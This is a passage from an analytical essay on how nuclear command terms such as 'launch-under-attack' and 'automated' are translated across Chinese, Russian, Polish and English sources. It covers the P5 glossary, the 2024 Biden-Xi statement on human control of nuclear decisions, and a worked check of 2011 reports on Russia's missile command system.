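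The scientists defined only the terms they thought people might misunderstand. They gave just a translation for the rest, including the two main names for launch timing, "launch-on-warning" (*yujing ji fashe*) and "launch-under-attack" (*yuxi ji fashe*). The glossary therefore does not show whether the attack in "launch-under-attack" begins when the enemy fires or when the first warhead explodes. American officials use the term for the earlier moment, while Khromov's notes support using it for the later one. The Chinese *yuxi*, "to meet with an attack", could fit either.

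The Chinese versions can also mislead, because *ji* means "at once" and a literal translation back into English would be "launch as soon as there is a warning". That sounds like a reflex, but the scientists were naming an option that leaves time for somebody to decide. The entry for "nuclear counterattack", *he fanji*, again gives no definition and doesn't say when the launch happens. The only English entry that begins with "early-warning" is for the satellite.

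The glossary defines "false-alarm rate", but its English and Chinese definitions contradict each other. The Chinese definition counts alarms triggered by events that are not real, while the English one counts "alarms triggered by real events", apparently because somebody dropped the negative. If a warning system raised 100 alarms and one was false, the rate would be 1 percent under the Chinese definition and 99 percent under the English one. The rest of the English entry makes the intended meaning fairly clear, so a specialist would notice the error. But reviewers in both countries missed it, and the false-alarm rate matters a great deal to anyone who might launch on warning.

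The scientists handled "limited deterrence" better. They wrote that scholars had reached no consensus on the term, and they listed its different uses. A similar note under "launch-under-attack" would have been more useful than the translation alone.

According to the National Academies, this project led to a glossary by the governments of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the P5), published in 2015. The second edition, the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), has 60 new terms in Chinese, English, French and Russian. None of them concerns launch timing, alert levels, command or automation. The nearest is perhaps the "two-person rule", but it appears in the section on nuclear security, next to the unauthorised removal of material. The group works by consensus, which may explain why it included terms such as "boiling water reactor" before any that its members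 disagree about.

Governments can agree on a glossary entry and still follow different practices. The P5 glossary defines "de-targeting" missiles as not targeting them on any state's territory in peacetime. The entry sets no limit on how quickly crews could restore the targets, and Russia's missile force says its command systems can retarget missiles promptly. All five governments could therefore honour the definition while keeping their missiles ready to be retargeted within minutes.

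The language versions also differ slightly. In English, Chinese and French, "nuclear declaratory policy" is publicly announced policy on nuclear forces. The Russian definition adds a word, making it policy on the *use* of nuclear forces. A government's announcement of how many warheads it planned to keep would fit the first definition better than the Russian one. The Russian text uses *kontrol'* both for "inspection" in "nondestructive inspection methods" and in the usual term for arms control. It translates "monitoring" with the borrowed word *monitoring*, which would be clearer than *kontrol'* when a Russian author means only collecting data.

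In the foreword, the five governments state that the glossary has no legal status, commits no country to a position, and does not change what a term means in a treaty or national law. The glossary is good evidence of wording that all five could accept in 2022, but a translator cannot assume that a Russian or Chinese officer uses a term the same way.

Shakirov proposed in 2023 that the five states add AI terms to their glossary. This would help with words such as *intellektualizatsiya*, but it would not resolve most of the confusion about nuclear command, because neither Perimeter's sensors nor a launch on warning needs AI. It might be more useful to define launch on warning and launch under attack by the event that must come before each, and "automated" and "automatic" by what happens if the operator does nothing.

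### The Biden-Xi statement of November 2024

The best-known agreed sentence about machines and nuclear weapons came from a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024, not from a glossary. The White House reported that they had affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's readout likewise puts people (*renlei*) in control (*kongzhi*) of the decision (*jueding*). *Kongzhi* is closer to the English "control" than the Russian *kontrol'* is, because it usually means having power over something rather than checking it. The English and Chinese therefore match well.

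The sentence covers only the decision step of the command chain. It would permit an automatic warning system, and it would permit software to choose the route for the order and to fire the missile once a valid order arrived.

The two governments could still disagree about when a person makes the decision. Surikov's automatic trigger for Perimeter would have fired only after a leader had switched it on in a crisis. A defender of such a device could argue that the leader had decided to use nuclear weapons if the sensors later registered an attack. A critic would answer that the leader had only authorised a machine to decide, since nobody would judge whether the readings were right. The critic has the better case if "control" includes the power to stop, but neither readout defines "control". The readouts also don't specify which people must keep control, so a junior crew with a checklist might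 count.

Each government wrote its own readout of the meeting, which makes the close match in wording more impressive, but the readouts are not a treaty. Russia was not involved.

### Five steps for checking a claim

Most claims about a machine in nuclear command can be tested with the same short procedure:

1. Find the original word. A full official name is best, because an abbreviation or a spokesman's adjective is easier to get wrong.
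2. Find a definition in that language, preferably from a standard or military glossary that was current when the author wrote.
3. Place each function on the command chain: detecting, assessing, deciding, transmitting or launching.
4. Compare a second translation of the same statement, in any language the reader knows.
5. Write down what remains unknown, including whether anybody has seen the original.

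The April 2011 reports on the missile force's fourth-generation command system are a good test case. The blogger's English translation describes the system as "automated", while Altair, writing in Polish on the same day, called it *automatyczny*, "automatic".

The Altair article uses the wrong adjective, but it also spells out the Russian name in Polish letters, beginning with *awtomatizirowannaja*. This is the feminine form of *avtomatizirovannyi*, which means "automated", so a Polish reader could have caught the error from the article alone. The 1990 state standard, which was in force in 2011, counts people as part of any automated system.

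The functions come next.

| Function | Russian Defense Policy | Altair, translated from Polish | Step in the command chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | "transmitting orders" | Passing on orders | Transmitting |
| Route | "directly to launchers, without intermediate echelons" | Can bypass intermediate nodes, using satellites | Transmitting |
| Plans | "automated exchange of employment plans" | Takes account of changed plans in real time | Transmitting |
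| Targets | "operational retargeting of missiles" | Assigns new targets to missiles | Transmitting, if orders carry the targets |
| Readiness | "monitoring the combat readiness of launchers" | Checks individual missiles and launchers | None |
| Faults | "malfunction scanning" | "Fully automatic" search for faults | None |

Neither report describes the system detecting an attack, assessing it or deciding on a response. ITAR-TASS, which the blogger also translates, adds that orders used to travel from a central command post through army, division and regiment. The system therefore changed how an order reached the launchers after somebody had issued it.

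The "operational" in "operational retargeting" probably translates the Russian *operativnyi*, which often means "prompt", although the English sounds like retargeting during operations. Altair's "in real time" supports the reading "prompt". The phrase "fully automatic" appears only in the Polish, where it describes the search for broken parts. Koval may have used it, or Altair may have added it. Either way, the claim is about maintenance, but a careless summary could easily apply it to the whole system.

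Altair names no news agency, but its details are so similar that it probably drew on the same announcement. It therefore does little to corroborate claims about what the system can do. The shared origin is useful for checking a translation, though, because two translators working from different statements would be expected to choose different words.

The DefenceTalk report of Karakayev's interview also uses "automated", and describes the fourth generation as based on "digital alert transmission systems". Here "alert" probably refers to signals sent to the troops, since the rest of the report is about communication links, but a reader could take it to mean early warning.

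The English and Polish reports do not establish whether an officer has to confirm an order before it moves on, or what a launcher's crew does when it arrives. The Russian text of the RIA Novosti item would show Koval's exact words but probably would not answer those questions. It is also unclear how much was new, because the blogger points out that a previous commander, Nikolai Solovtsov, had credited the third generation with very similar abilities in 2007.

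A writer following these steps in 2011 could have reported that Russia was introducing an automated network for sending orders straight to its missile launchers, that the missile force had described something similar four years earlier, and that neither report covered how anyone would decide to launch.
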